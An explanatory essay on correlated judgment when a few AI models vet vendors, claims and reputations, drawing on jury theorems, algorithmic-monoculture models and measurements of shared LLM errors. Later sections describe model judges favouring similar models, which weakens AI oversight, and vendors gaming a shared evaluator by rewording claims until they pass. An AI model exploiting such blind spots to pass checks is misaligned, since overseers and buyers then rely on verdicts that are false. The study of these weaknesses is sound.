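# Correlated judgment when a few AI models vet vendors, claims and reputations for everyone

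## What does it mean for a few AI models to vet vendors, claims and reputations?

Vetting means checking a vendor, a claim or a person before relying on them. People have long left part of this work to others: banks consult credit bureaus, diners read reviews, and newspaper readers trust editors to have checked the facts. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now do some of it too. An assistant can search the web for information about a firm and give an opinion in a minute or so, for little or no money. A handful of companies run the assistants that most people use, so a few models produce a very large number of opinions about whom to trust.

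Suppose the owner of a small brewery wants to buy steel fittings from a firm she has never dealt with, and the firm asks for 40% of the price in advance. She asks an AI assistant whether the firm is reliable. The assistant searches an index, which is a stored catalogue of web pages, using a few queries such as the firm's name with "complaints" or "company registration". The search returns a dozen pages, including the firm's own site, a trade directory entry, four customer reviews and a forum post about a late delivery. The model may give the directory more weight than the firm's account of itself, and discount the forum post because it is five years old. These weightings come from the model's training and its developer's instructions, and nobody wrote them down. The assistant concludes that the firm looks genuine but that a smaller deposit would be wise. The owner can then pay, negotiate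 or look elsewhere. If she uses an agent, which is software that acts for her as well as answering her, the agent may place the order itself.

Now a second buyer, who runs a dairy, asks a rival product about the same firm. The two answers may not be independent, though the buyers might assume they are. Both products may query the same search index. Even if they don't, the web has few pages about a small maker of fittings, so both may find the same four reviews. Both may also weigh those pages with the same base model, the large trained network that one developer builds and other companies rent. If the base models differ, their developers have probably still trained them on overlapping text, since so much of it comes from the same public web.

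Ten years ago, two buyers using an ordinary search engine would already have found the same four reviews. But one might have noticed that three of the four were posted in the same week, and the other might have phoned a former customer. When both buyers use the same AI model, it also reads and weighs the reviews for them, so some of that difference between buyers disappears.

### Terms

An *evaluator* is a model, agency or platform whose verdict others use to decide whom or what to trust. The *ground truth* is the fact that the verdict should match, and someone has to establish it without the evaluator's help. For the brewer, it is whether the fittings arrive on time and hold pressure. Ground truth is often hard to establish, especially after a negative verdict. If the brewer pays, she will find out whether the verdict was right, but if a warning puts her off, she never will.

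Two evaluators have *correlated errors* when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Agreement alone doesn't show this, since two evaluators that are always right also always agree. If two assistants each misjudge one supplier in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge about one supplier in a hundred. If their mistakes coincide completely, both will misjudge one in ten, and asking the second assistant will catch none of the first one's mistakes.

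In a *monoculture*, all or most decision-makers rely on one evaluator, or on several that behave as one. In a *polyculture*, they rely on evaluators that differ from one another. The number of brands in a market does not show which of the two it is. A person who checks an assistant's verdict with a Google search may not be consulting a separate source, because Google's generated answers and its traditional search are becoming one product, as Haynes (2026) reported in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits the company's AI investments with driving growth in search queries, which is now at its fastest in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). One brand can also include several evaluators. Since October 2026, people with free Gemini accounts have had only the lightest of Google's models, while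 subscribers get stronger ones, so two Gemini users may get different verdicts on the same firm.

### How much of this already happens

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month. Most of what these people ask has nothing to do with trust, but OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that the use of search within ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year, and the brewer's question triggers a search.

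The figures closest to vetting come from shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that some 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. Likewise, more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, while agents placed about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds it had processed over the same days a year earlier. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, took both dollar figures from the *New York Times* and interpreted them as a flop. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, pointed out that the technology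 was three months old.

Agent orders are growing fast from that tiny base. Forter, a fraud-prevention company that sees orders across a network of online merchants, counted 197 times as many agent orders during the holiday week as in the previous year's peak season. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts the average agent order this season at $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Meta's agent, Muse, placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). For now, people let assistants do much of the choosing but still make the payment themselves, although they see only the options the assistant mentioned.

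Retailers can see part of this vetting in their traffic data. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that clicks from AI services to US retail sites on Cyber Monday rose 91% in a year. Visits that began with such a click ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, compared with 17% more often a year earlier. Some of this difference may reflect trust in the assistant's advice, but a person who clicks through after a long conversation about headphones has often made up their mind already. The click data also leave out shops that the assistant advised against or never mentioned, because nobody clicked through to them.

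The audience-measurement company Comscore estimated, in figures that Rijo cites, that ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts across seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. The chance that two prompts drawn at random went to the same assistant fell from a little over one half in January to between 35% and 38% in June, depending on how the five smaller assistants split the rest. By brand, at least, the US market moved towards polyculture in half a year. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, and the shares cover prompts of every kind, so the figures are only a rough guide to which assistants answer questions like the brewer's.

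Much less is known about companies that check their suppliers this way. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models reach more than two million businesses, but that total covers every business use, from writing code to answering customers' emails. Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) a minute for software that calls on them directly, and some of that software may well screen vendors under another company's name. Neither figure separates out supplier checks, and the shopping data are a poor substitute because a purchasing department can demand documents, call references and visit the factory. The shopping data are an equally poor guide to how often people ask a model about a landlord, a job candidate or a news story.

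### Why people want it

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old point in the theory of knowledge, that no one has the time, mental capacity or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. A brewer buying metal fittings, for example, can't read a metallurgical certificate, and a consultant who can would cost more than the fittings. An AI assistant that gets such questions right most of the time helps her, and it helps buyers who never had access to a consultant even more.

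AI agents also need vetting, and at machine speed. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose certifying agents' properties and behaviour. A certification system could warn other agents not to deal with one that lacks certain safeguards, much as a web browser flags a site without a secure connection. A verdict could then take effect without a person reading it.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest case for the benefits. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) includes a proposal for "reliability tracking", a browser tool that rates public figures and organisations on their past statements and attaches a warning to the unreliable ones. The tool would compile a database of a person's public statements, sample specific claims from it, date them, and sort them into statements of fact, predictions and promises.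 A language model would then score each claim by checking facts against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and whether the person kept their promises in good time. The tool would combine these scores into a rating for each type of claim and let readers see how it reached that rating. It might also identify patterns by topic. For example, it could show that a chief executive is reliable about sales but unreliable about launch dates, a difference that a single overall reputation would obscure.

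Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. The range is wide because evaluating a single claim might take thousands of tokens, and a useful record might contain anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. As a rough check, Forethought's essay prices high-quality models at about one to ten cents per thousand output tokens. At two thousand output tokens per claim, a hundred claims would cost $2 to $20, and ten thousand would cost $200 to $2,000. An assessment for cents would therefore need cheaper models or a very light look at each claim. Forethought says the tool may be a little expensive for one person to run each time, but makes sense where others can reuse the assessment. Even the higher costs stop mattering once many readers share the result, which gives everyone a standing reason to use the same assessment.

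The proposal is a sketch, and Forethought lists many unresolved problems. Many claims are vague, so it suggests averaging over plausible readings. Controversial subjects may have no agreed ground truth, so users might name the sources they trust, which would restore some variety. People who know that a tool is scoring them may say only dull, safe things or delete old statements that have aged badly, though the tool could track who does so. Unreliable speakers will attack the ratings, and some may set up rival tools or sue. Forethought thinks the technical problems look manageable and worries more about whether people would care enough to use the tool and whether they would trust it.

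Forethought hopes that people will behave differently when they know someone will check. It describes two states in which a society can settle. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are true, so a suspected lie stands out and is worth investigating, and honesty is generally the best policy. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies are unremarkable, few people are punished for telling them, and lying often makes sense. Easier checking might move a society from the second state towards the first. Let *g* be what a vendor gains from a false claim, *L* what it loses if exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. Lying is profitable when *g* > *pL*. With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $20,000, it is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 5%. Easier checking raises *p*. A record that every buyer consults also raises *L*, because an exposed liar loses all of them, not just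 the one who found out. This second effect is an argument for one shared evaluator over many private ones.

It works only if the evaluator is right. If a shared record wrongly marks an honest firm as unreliable, that firm also loses *L* and will struggle to find a buyer who has not seen the mark. Switching to a different model helps only when that model doesn't make the same mistake, and researchers have begun to measure how often models' mistakes differ.

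If a vendor can consult the evaluator too, it can influence *p* rather than leave it to chance. It can test a claim on the same assistant its customers use, keep rewording it, and publish the version that gets through. This is *gaming*, which means raising one's score with an evaluator without improving what the score is meant to measure. When buyers share an evaluator, a trick that works on one of them is likely to work on most of them.

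The company that runs the evaluator chooses which sources count and how bad a record must be before the evaluator issues a warning. Those choices influence which firms find customers and which people others believe. The company could keep that influence even after the evaluator's verdicts had become poor, because so many people already relied on them.

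## What is lost when many judges make the same mistakes?

Suppose 1,000 buyers consider the same dishonest vendor, and each has a 5% chance of trusting it and losing their money. If they judge independently, about 50 of them will be cheated. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so fewer than 30 victims or more than 70 would be rare. Now suppose all 1,000 follow one shared evaluator, which also has a 5% chance of misjudging the vendor. The average is still 50 victims, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is cheated and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are.

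Sharing an evaluator does not by itself create more victims. Each buyer runs the same 5% risk whether or not others use the same evaluator, so someone who cares only about her own deposit has no reason to mind sharing. If the shared evaluator errs only 4% of the time, she should prefer it, and the average number of victims falls to 40.

The wider spread in the number of victims does harm when each victim's loss depends on how many others there are. Suppose the buyers have set up a fund that can compensate 100 people. Under independent judgment, the chance of more than 100 victims is below one in a billion, so the fund can almost certainly pay everyone. Under shared judgment, there are no victims nineteen times in twenty, but the other time there are 1,000 and 900 of them get nothing. On average, practically no victims go uncompensated in the first case, and 45 do in the second. Informal help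 is limited in the same way, since a brewer with faulty fittings can borrow some from a neighbour, but not if the neighbour bought from the same firm.

This matters even when buyers only partly share an evaluator. If any two buyers' mistakes have correlation *r*, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide, the variance of the number of victims among *n* buyers is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the mistakes were independent. With 1,000 buyers, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance about 100 times larger and raises the standard deviation from 7 to 69.

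Some of this evens out over many vendors. If the 1,000 buyers face 100 dishonest vendors, and the shared evaluator's mistakes about them are unrelated, it will let through about five, and an average buyer will fall for about five under either system. This stops when one change affects many cases at once, such as a new way of forging certificates that the evaluator can't detect. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, trace the usual worry about monoculture to this kind of shock and to the comparison with farming, where one pathogen can destroy a crop that every field shares. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against settling the matter by a quick analogy with agriculture. They have a point, because the analogy leaves out an advantage of concentrated failures. A fraud with 1,000 victims is much more likely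 to attract police attention than one with 50.

### What a second opinion is worth

A careful buyer might ask several judges and go with the majority. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and approaches certainty.

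If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, a majority of five 0.9%, and a majority of nine about 0.09%. A majority of nine is wrong only when at least five judges err on the same question. There are 126 ways to pick five judges out of nine, so the chance that exactly five err is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or 0.083%, and the chance that six or more err adds less than 0.01%. If the nine judges are copies of one another, however, they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is still wrong 10% of the time and the money spent on the other eight is wasted.

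Judges can lose their independence without conferring or copying each other. According to the encyclopedia entry, they can still make the same mistakes because something else has influenced them all, such as the same witness, the same method or a noisy room. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in court and on many expert panels. Jurors see one body of evidence about the crime rather than the crime itself, so if that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

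The brewer's panel of assistants is in much the same position if they all read the same four reviews. Suppose that in 95% of cases the reviews are honest, and each of nine judges is right 93% of the time. In the other 5% someone has faked the reviews, and each judge is right only 33% of the time. Each judge is then right 90% of the time overall (0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33%). Suppose also that, apart from the effect of the shared reviews, the judges' mistakes are independent. The majority is now wrong 4.3% of the time, nearly fifty times the rate given by Condorcet's calculation. Adding judges won't help, because a very large panel is almost certain to be right when the reviews are honest and almost certain to be wrong when they are fake, so its error rate climbs towards 5%.

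The judges' mistakes are independent within the honest cases and within the faked ones, but the theorem still can't be applied to the faked cases. It also requires each judge to be right more often than wrong, and in the faked cases each judge is more often wrong, so a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) argues that this problem is general, because holding more of the shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that the voters are competent in every one of those circumstances.

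Survey researchers have long had a way to put a number on this kind of loss. Interviewing two people from the same household tells a pollster less than interviewing two strangers, because members of a household tend to resemble one another. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for how many independent interviews a set of related ones is worth. Applied to judges, it gives the *effective number of votes*:

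n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula comes from comparing variances. If one judge's error has variance *s*², the average error of *k* independent judges has variance *s*²/*k*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, the same factor that widened the spread among the 1,000 buyers. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average error would have the same variance.

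With a correlation of 0.5, two judges are worth 1.33 independent votes, three are worth 1.5, nine are worth 1.8, and 99 are worth 1.98. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so no panel at this correlation is worth more than two independent judges. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly concluded that dependent experts who give numerical estimates are worth a smaller number of independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied Kish's formula to nine AI models on one language task and found a ceiling of about 2.6 votes.

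The effective number of votes can make a panel look more accurate than it is. In the example with the faked reviews, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.19, which makes the nine judges worth about 3.6 votes. Yet the panel is wrong 4.3% of the time, while just three independent judges would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Kish's formula uses the average correlation between pairs of judges, which does not capture how often five or more err together and make the majority wrong. The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, counted a panel of 32 models as about two votes when they scored each answer as right or wrong, and as four to six and a half when they measured how varied the errors were.

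Judges making the same mistakes does extra harm only when their opinions would otherwise have been combined. A buyer who asks just one assistant gets the same quality of advice whether or not everyone else asks it too. That buyer can still be worse off, though, because a market can combine people's opinions without any of them intending it.

### When buyers compete for the same supplier

In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared, more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times. The usual view had been that it improves decisions in normal times but occasionally causes a disaster. Their paper is about employers and job candidates, but an example with three suppliers is enough to show how decisions get worse.

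In a simple example, one supplier is good, two are equally bad, and each can serve only one buyer. Two buyers choose in random order, and each takes the highest supplier on her list that is still available. A buyer can make her list with her own in-house tool or with a shared model. An in-house tool ranks the good supplier first 60% of the time, and the shared model does so 65% of the time. When either ranks a bad supplier first, it ranks the good one second 60% of the time. The two in-house tools err independently, but two buyers who use the shared model get the same list.

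If both buyers use the shared model, the first takes the top-ranked supplier and the second takes the next one. One of them gets the good supplier if it is ranked first or second. The chance of that is 65% + (35% × 60%), or 86%.

If each buyer uses her own tool, the first gets the good supplier 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases she takes a bad one, and the second buyer then consults her own list. The good supplier is first on that list 60% of the time and second 24% of the time (40% × 60%). In half of the cases where it is second, the first buyer has already taken the bad supplier above it. So when the first buyer fails, the second succeeds 60% + 12%, or 72%, of the time. The chance that one of the two gets the good supplier is 60% + (40% × 72%), or 88.8%.

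The less accurate tools do better because they are more likely to be right after a mistake. When the shared model has ranked a bad supplier first, its second choice is right 60% of the time, compared with 72% for a fresh look with an in-house tool.

The buyers will switch to the shared model even if they notice this, because each does better with it whatever the other does. The table shows a buyer's chance of getting the good supplier, averaged over going first and second.

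| | The other buyer uses an in-house tool | The other buyer uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| She uses an in-house tool | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| She uses the shared model | 47.6% | 43.0% |

The deciding comparison is in the right-hand column, where the other buyer uses the shared model. If she uses it too, she gets the good supplier 65% of the time when she goes first and 21% when she goes second, an average of 43%. If she switches to her own tool, she gets it 60% of the time when she goes first. When she goes second, the other buyer has left it for her 35% of the time, and she then finds it 72% of the time, which makes 25.2%. Her average falls slightly, to 42.6%. In the left-hand column, where the other buyer uses their own tool, the shared model gets her the good supplier 65% of the time when she goes first. When she goes second, the other buyer has missed it 40% of the time, and she then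 finds it 75.5% of the time (65% plus half of 21%), which makes 30.2% and an average of 47.6%.

Both buyers therefore choose the shared model, and each gets the good supplier 43% of the time, when each could have had 44.4%. They do best together when one uses the shared model and the other uses her own tool, because one of them then gets the good supplier 90.2% of the time. This arrangement does not last, because the buyer using her own tool would gain 0.4 percentage points by switching to the shared model.

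The result holds only if the shared model is better than the in-house tools, but not much better. With the other numbers unchanged, both buyers adopt the shared model once it ranks the good supplier first more than about 64.3% of the time, but this leaves them worse off than using two in-house tools only if that figure is below 72%. Above 72%, the shared model's greater accuracy makes up for the lack of a second look.

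Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for two employers. However accurate the private evaluations are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms would adopt, even though both would be better off if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can make every driver's journey longer. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its own second choice. Second, the firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking.

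These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking, but not all. In the widely used Plackett–Luce model, sharing has no effect, and a firm does best with the most accurate ranking it can get. With some patterns of error and 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate one of its own. Where sharing does cause a loss, the loss can be small. In one of the paper's examples, it is about 4% of the total value of the people hired. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the shared algorithm and would get 0.552 without it.

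The third result also depends on scarcity. If the good supplier could serve both buyers, each buyer would get it 65% of the time with the shared model and 60% of the time with her own tool, and neither buyer's choice would affect the other's. The shared model would then be better on average, even though the chance that both buyers miss the good supplier would rise from 16% to 35%. Small workshops, rented flats and job applicants are scarce in this sense. A software product can usually serve one more customer. Any number of people can believe a true news story at once, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to checking claims.

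### Many employers and many applicants

With two buyers the difference is a few percentage points, but it can be much larger with many. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a labour market with many employers and more applicants than jobs. Every applicant has a true value, which is the same for all employers but hidden from them. Each employer sees only a score, which is the true value plus a random error. In a monoculture, the error for a given applicant is the same for all employers, while in a polyculture each employer's error is independent. Applicants have their own preferences among the employers. The market settles into a *stable matching*, in which no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to what they have. In this model, that means every employer makes an offer to anyone whose score is above a common cutoff, and applicants take the offer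 they like best.

Under monoculture, an applicant has one score, and one unlucky error can shut her out of every job. Under polyculture, she finds work if her highest score from any employer is above the cutoff. Judging people by their highest score can work very well. Suppose there are 25 employers and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A single score has a standard deviation of 0.29 around an applicant's true value. The highest of 25 scores is almost always close to the true value plus 0.46, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Since nearly everyone's highest score is too high by about the same amount, ranking people by those scores puts them in nearly the right order. As the number of employers grows, the chance of finding a job approaches 1 for applicants whose value puts them among the best and 0 for everyone else, even though the employers exchange no information. Under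 monoculture, adding employers doesn't reduce the error in who gets hired.

Employers can therefore do much better under polyculture, even if each one's own judgment is much worse than the shared algorithm. For applicants, the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work under both systems, and only who gets hired changes. Everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets it at the employer she likes best, because a score good enough for one employer is good enough for all. Under polyculture, many people have to settle for a lower choice. Monoculture may therefore give a strong applicant a better chance of her favourite job but a higher risk of having none.

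The favourable result for polyculture holds when very large errors are very rare, as with a bell curve. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that the opposite happens when the errors have a long tail, meaning that a judge occasionally overrates someone enormously. With enough employers, nearly every applicant is wildly overrated by at least one of them, and these overestimates decide who gets the jobs. In the limit, every applicant has the same chance of a job, whatever her true value.

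A dishonest vendor can also benefit from independent judgments by approaching many buyers. If each of 50 buyers has an independent 5% chance of trusting it, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one victim. If all 50 use the same evaluator, the chance stays at 5%. Peng and Garg find the same effect in job and college applications: sending out more of them helps under polyculture but not under monoculture. That favours applicants who can apply widely, and it also makes polyculture less accurate, because employers can't easily tell a strong applicant from one who sent out many applications.

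Hedden and Raghavan raise further doubts about how much polyculture would gain in practice. Both market models assume that separate judges err independently, but hiring managers share prejudices, for example about accents and good looks, and separate algorithms evaluate the same résumés. The more their errors overlap, the less a polyculture can gain from having many judges. A shared evaluator could also, in principle, combine many opinions.

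### How large can the loss be?

Peng and Garg compare a market in which everyone must use the shared ranking with one in which nobody does, but real buyers can usually choose. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, ask how much value can be lost when buyers choose for themselves. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper was by Jon Kleinberg.) In their model, any number of firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each firm picks from a menu of private and shared rankings. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by switching rankings on its own. The *price of anarchy* is the best total value the firms could achieve with those menus, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. The paper proves that it is never more than 2. In the example of the three suppliers, it is 90.2% divided by 86%, or about 1.05.

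The proof compares what each firm gets in the best arrangement with what it could get in the equilibrium. In the equilibrium, an earlier firm would already have taken some of the candidates hired in the best arrangement. If those candidates account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the firms in the equilibrium together already have at least that half. Otherwise, at least half of the value comes from candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. If each firm switched to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement while the others kept theirs, the values the firms would get from these separate switches would add up to at least that half, on average. But no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already have at least half of the best total.

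A ratio of 2 means losing half the value, and the paper constructs a market where the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 2. The market has two valuable candidates, one slightly better than the other, and a vast number of worthless ones. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. A second shared ranking always places both valuable candidates near the top, in random order. If all the firms used the second ranking, they would hire both. But each firm prefers the first ranking because the firm might get to pick before the others, so together they hire the best candidate and almost never the other valuable one.

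Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit their model. This is reassuring about ordinary random errors, but the proof relies on conditions that vetting may not meet. For any two candidates, a ranking must be at least as likely to put the better one above the worse one as the reverse, regardless of how the other candidates are ranked. If a bias makes the wrong order up to twice as likely as the right one, the bound on the loss rises from 2 to 5, and with no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A vendor who learns to fool the shared evaluator creates this kind of bias.

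The bound also assumes that no candidate has negative value, but a bad supplier often does. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the good supplier earns its buyer $1,000 and each bad one costs its buyer $780. On average, the two buyers together make about $21 with in-house tools and lose about $29 with the shared model, yet each would still choose the shared model. They would do better not to buy at all, an option that the model does not include, but a buyer who trusts the list may not know that. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the general point that when bad choices cost money, sharing can turn a gain into a loss, and a ratio between the two no longer means much.

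Hedden and Raghavan take more comfort from the bound. They argue that when everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates the algorithm overlooked, so independent evaluation should survive wherever it is worth having. That is plausible for a large company with a purchasing department, but less so for the brewer, who would have to pay for a private evaluation and might never learn whether it was better than the free one. Their argument also assumes that somebody still offers independent evaluations. The bound compares the equilibrium with the best firms could do with the available rankings, so if in-house tools disappear because nobody uses them, the measured loss shrinks even though decisions get no better.

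These models also describe a single round of choices, but buyers learn from one another over time. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people who arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people stop choosing it, and its record never recovers. One such run is enough to mislead everyone when they all see the same record, but if people are split into groups that see only their own members' results, it would have to happen in every group. In the simulations, society failed more often to identify the better option under a shared record than under separate ones, and more groups meant fewer failures.

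This gain has a drawback, because each person in a small group has less information to go on. A single shared evaluator could also avoid the trap by sending some buyers to vendors with thin or unlucky records. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would do this enough, because those buyers would be taking a risk mainly for the benefit of later buyers.

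## How far do today's models make the same mistakes?

A second assistant protects the brewer only if it misjudges different suppliers than the first one does. Researchers have mostly used exam questions to test whether models make the same mistakes, because exams come with answer keys and hundreds of models have already answered the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards, which publish many models' answers to the same tests. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's HELM. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being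 right.

Every HELM question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When both models were wrong, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which puts chance agreement at about 13%, but the average pair agreed 42% of the time. One pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's Palmyra, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

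Models from the same company agreed on their errors slightly more than other pairs did. With other characteristics held fixed, sharing a company made two models that were both wrong more likely to give the same wrong answer, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and about 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which only the Hugging Face data recorded, added about 8 points. These effects are small compared with the 29 points by which the average Hugging Face pair exceeded chance, so models from unrelated companies must also agree far more than chance predicts. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than inaccurate ones, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

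Shared mistakes also distort the result when one model grades another. Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a weaker model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. The judge has no answer key, so it accepts any answer that matches its own. If the two give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15 questions, the judge accepts all nine. It also rejects the five right answers that the weaker model gave where the judge was wrong. The weaker model therefore scores 64 instead of 60. If the two had given the same wrong answer to only five of the 15, as expected by chance with three wrong options per question, the score would have been 60.

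Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the best model from each company as a judge. The judges inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, and marked down stronger models for correct answers that differed from the judges' own. An assistant that checks another assistant's report on a supplier can likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself.

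### Are better models more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity across all questions, including those that one or both models got right. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement, *c*_obs, with the agreement expected of two independent models that are equally accurate, *c*_exp:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

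Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and they choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 86% of the questions, CAPA is (86 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or 0.25. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts, and 1 is the maximum. When a model's probabilities for the options are available, Goel and colleagues use them instead of its single choice, so that a 51% preference counts for less than a 99% one.

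Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. If people use one model to vet AI agents, agents built on similar models may get better verdicts than they deserve.

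Better models can make fewer joint mistakes even when their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer mistakes overall. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in 15.3% of cases. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5%. The brewer is much safer with the second pair, although a second opinion there catches a slightly smaller share of the first model's mistakes (45%, compared with 49% in the first pair).

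### What panels of models achieve

The nine judges in Kohli's panel came from seven model families and included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

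On the first set of questions, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two further sets, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. This comparison slightly understates the value of a panel, because a buyer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. The average judge was right about 67.5% of the time on the first set, so someone who would otherwise pick a judge at random gains four or five percentage points by using the panel.

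All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If equally accurate judges had made their errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Kohli also simulated judges that kept their individual patterns of error but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's. Kohli then tried to close such gaps by combining the votes differently, such as by giving more weight to accurate judges or estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Across four sets of questions, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even though the weighting by accuracy used the answer key. Another method, which accounted for the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on one set but did worse than a simple majority on another. When the judges reasoned step by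 step before answering, their average correlation rose to 0.46.

By the same measure, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels at a time from the pooled human labels, so the panels weren't made up of the same people from one question to the next. The ground truth also came from that pool. People's advantage over the models is therefore less certain than the low figure for the models.

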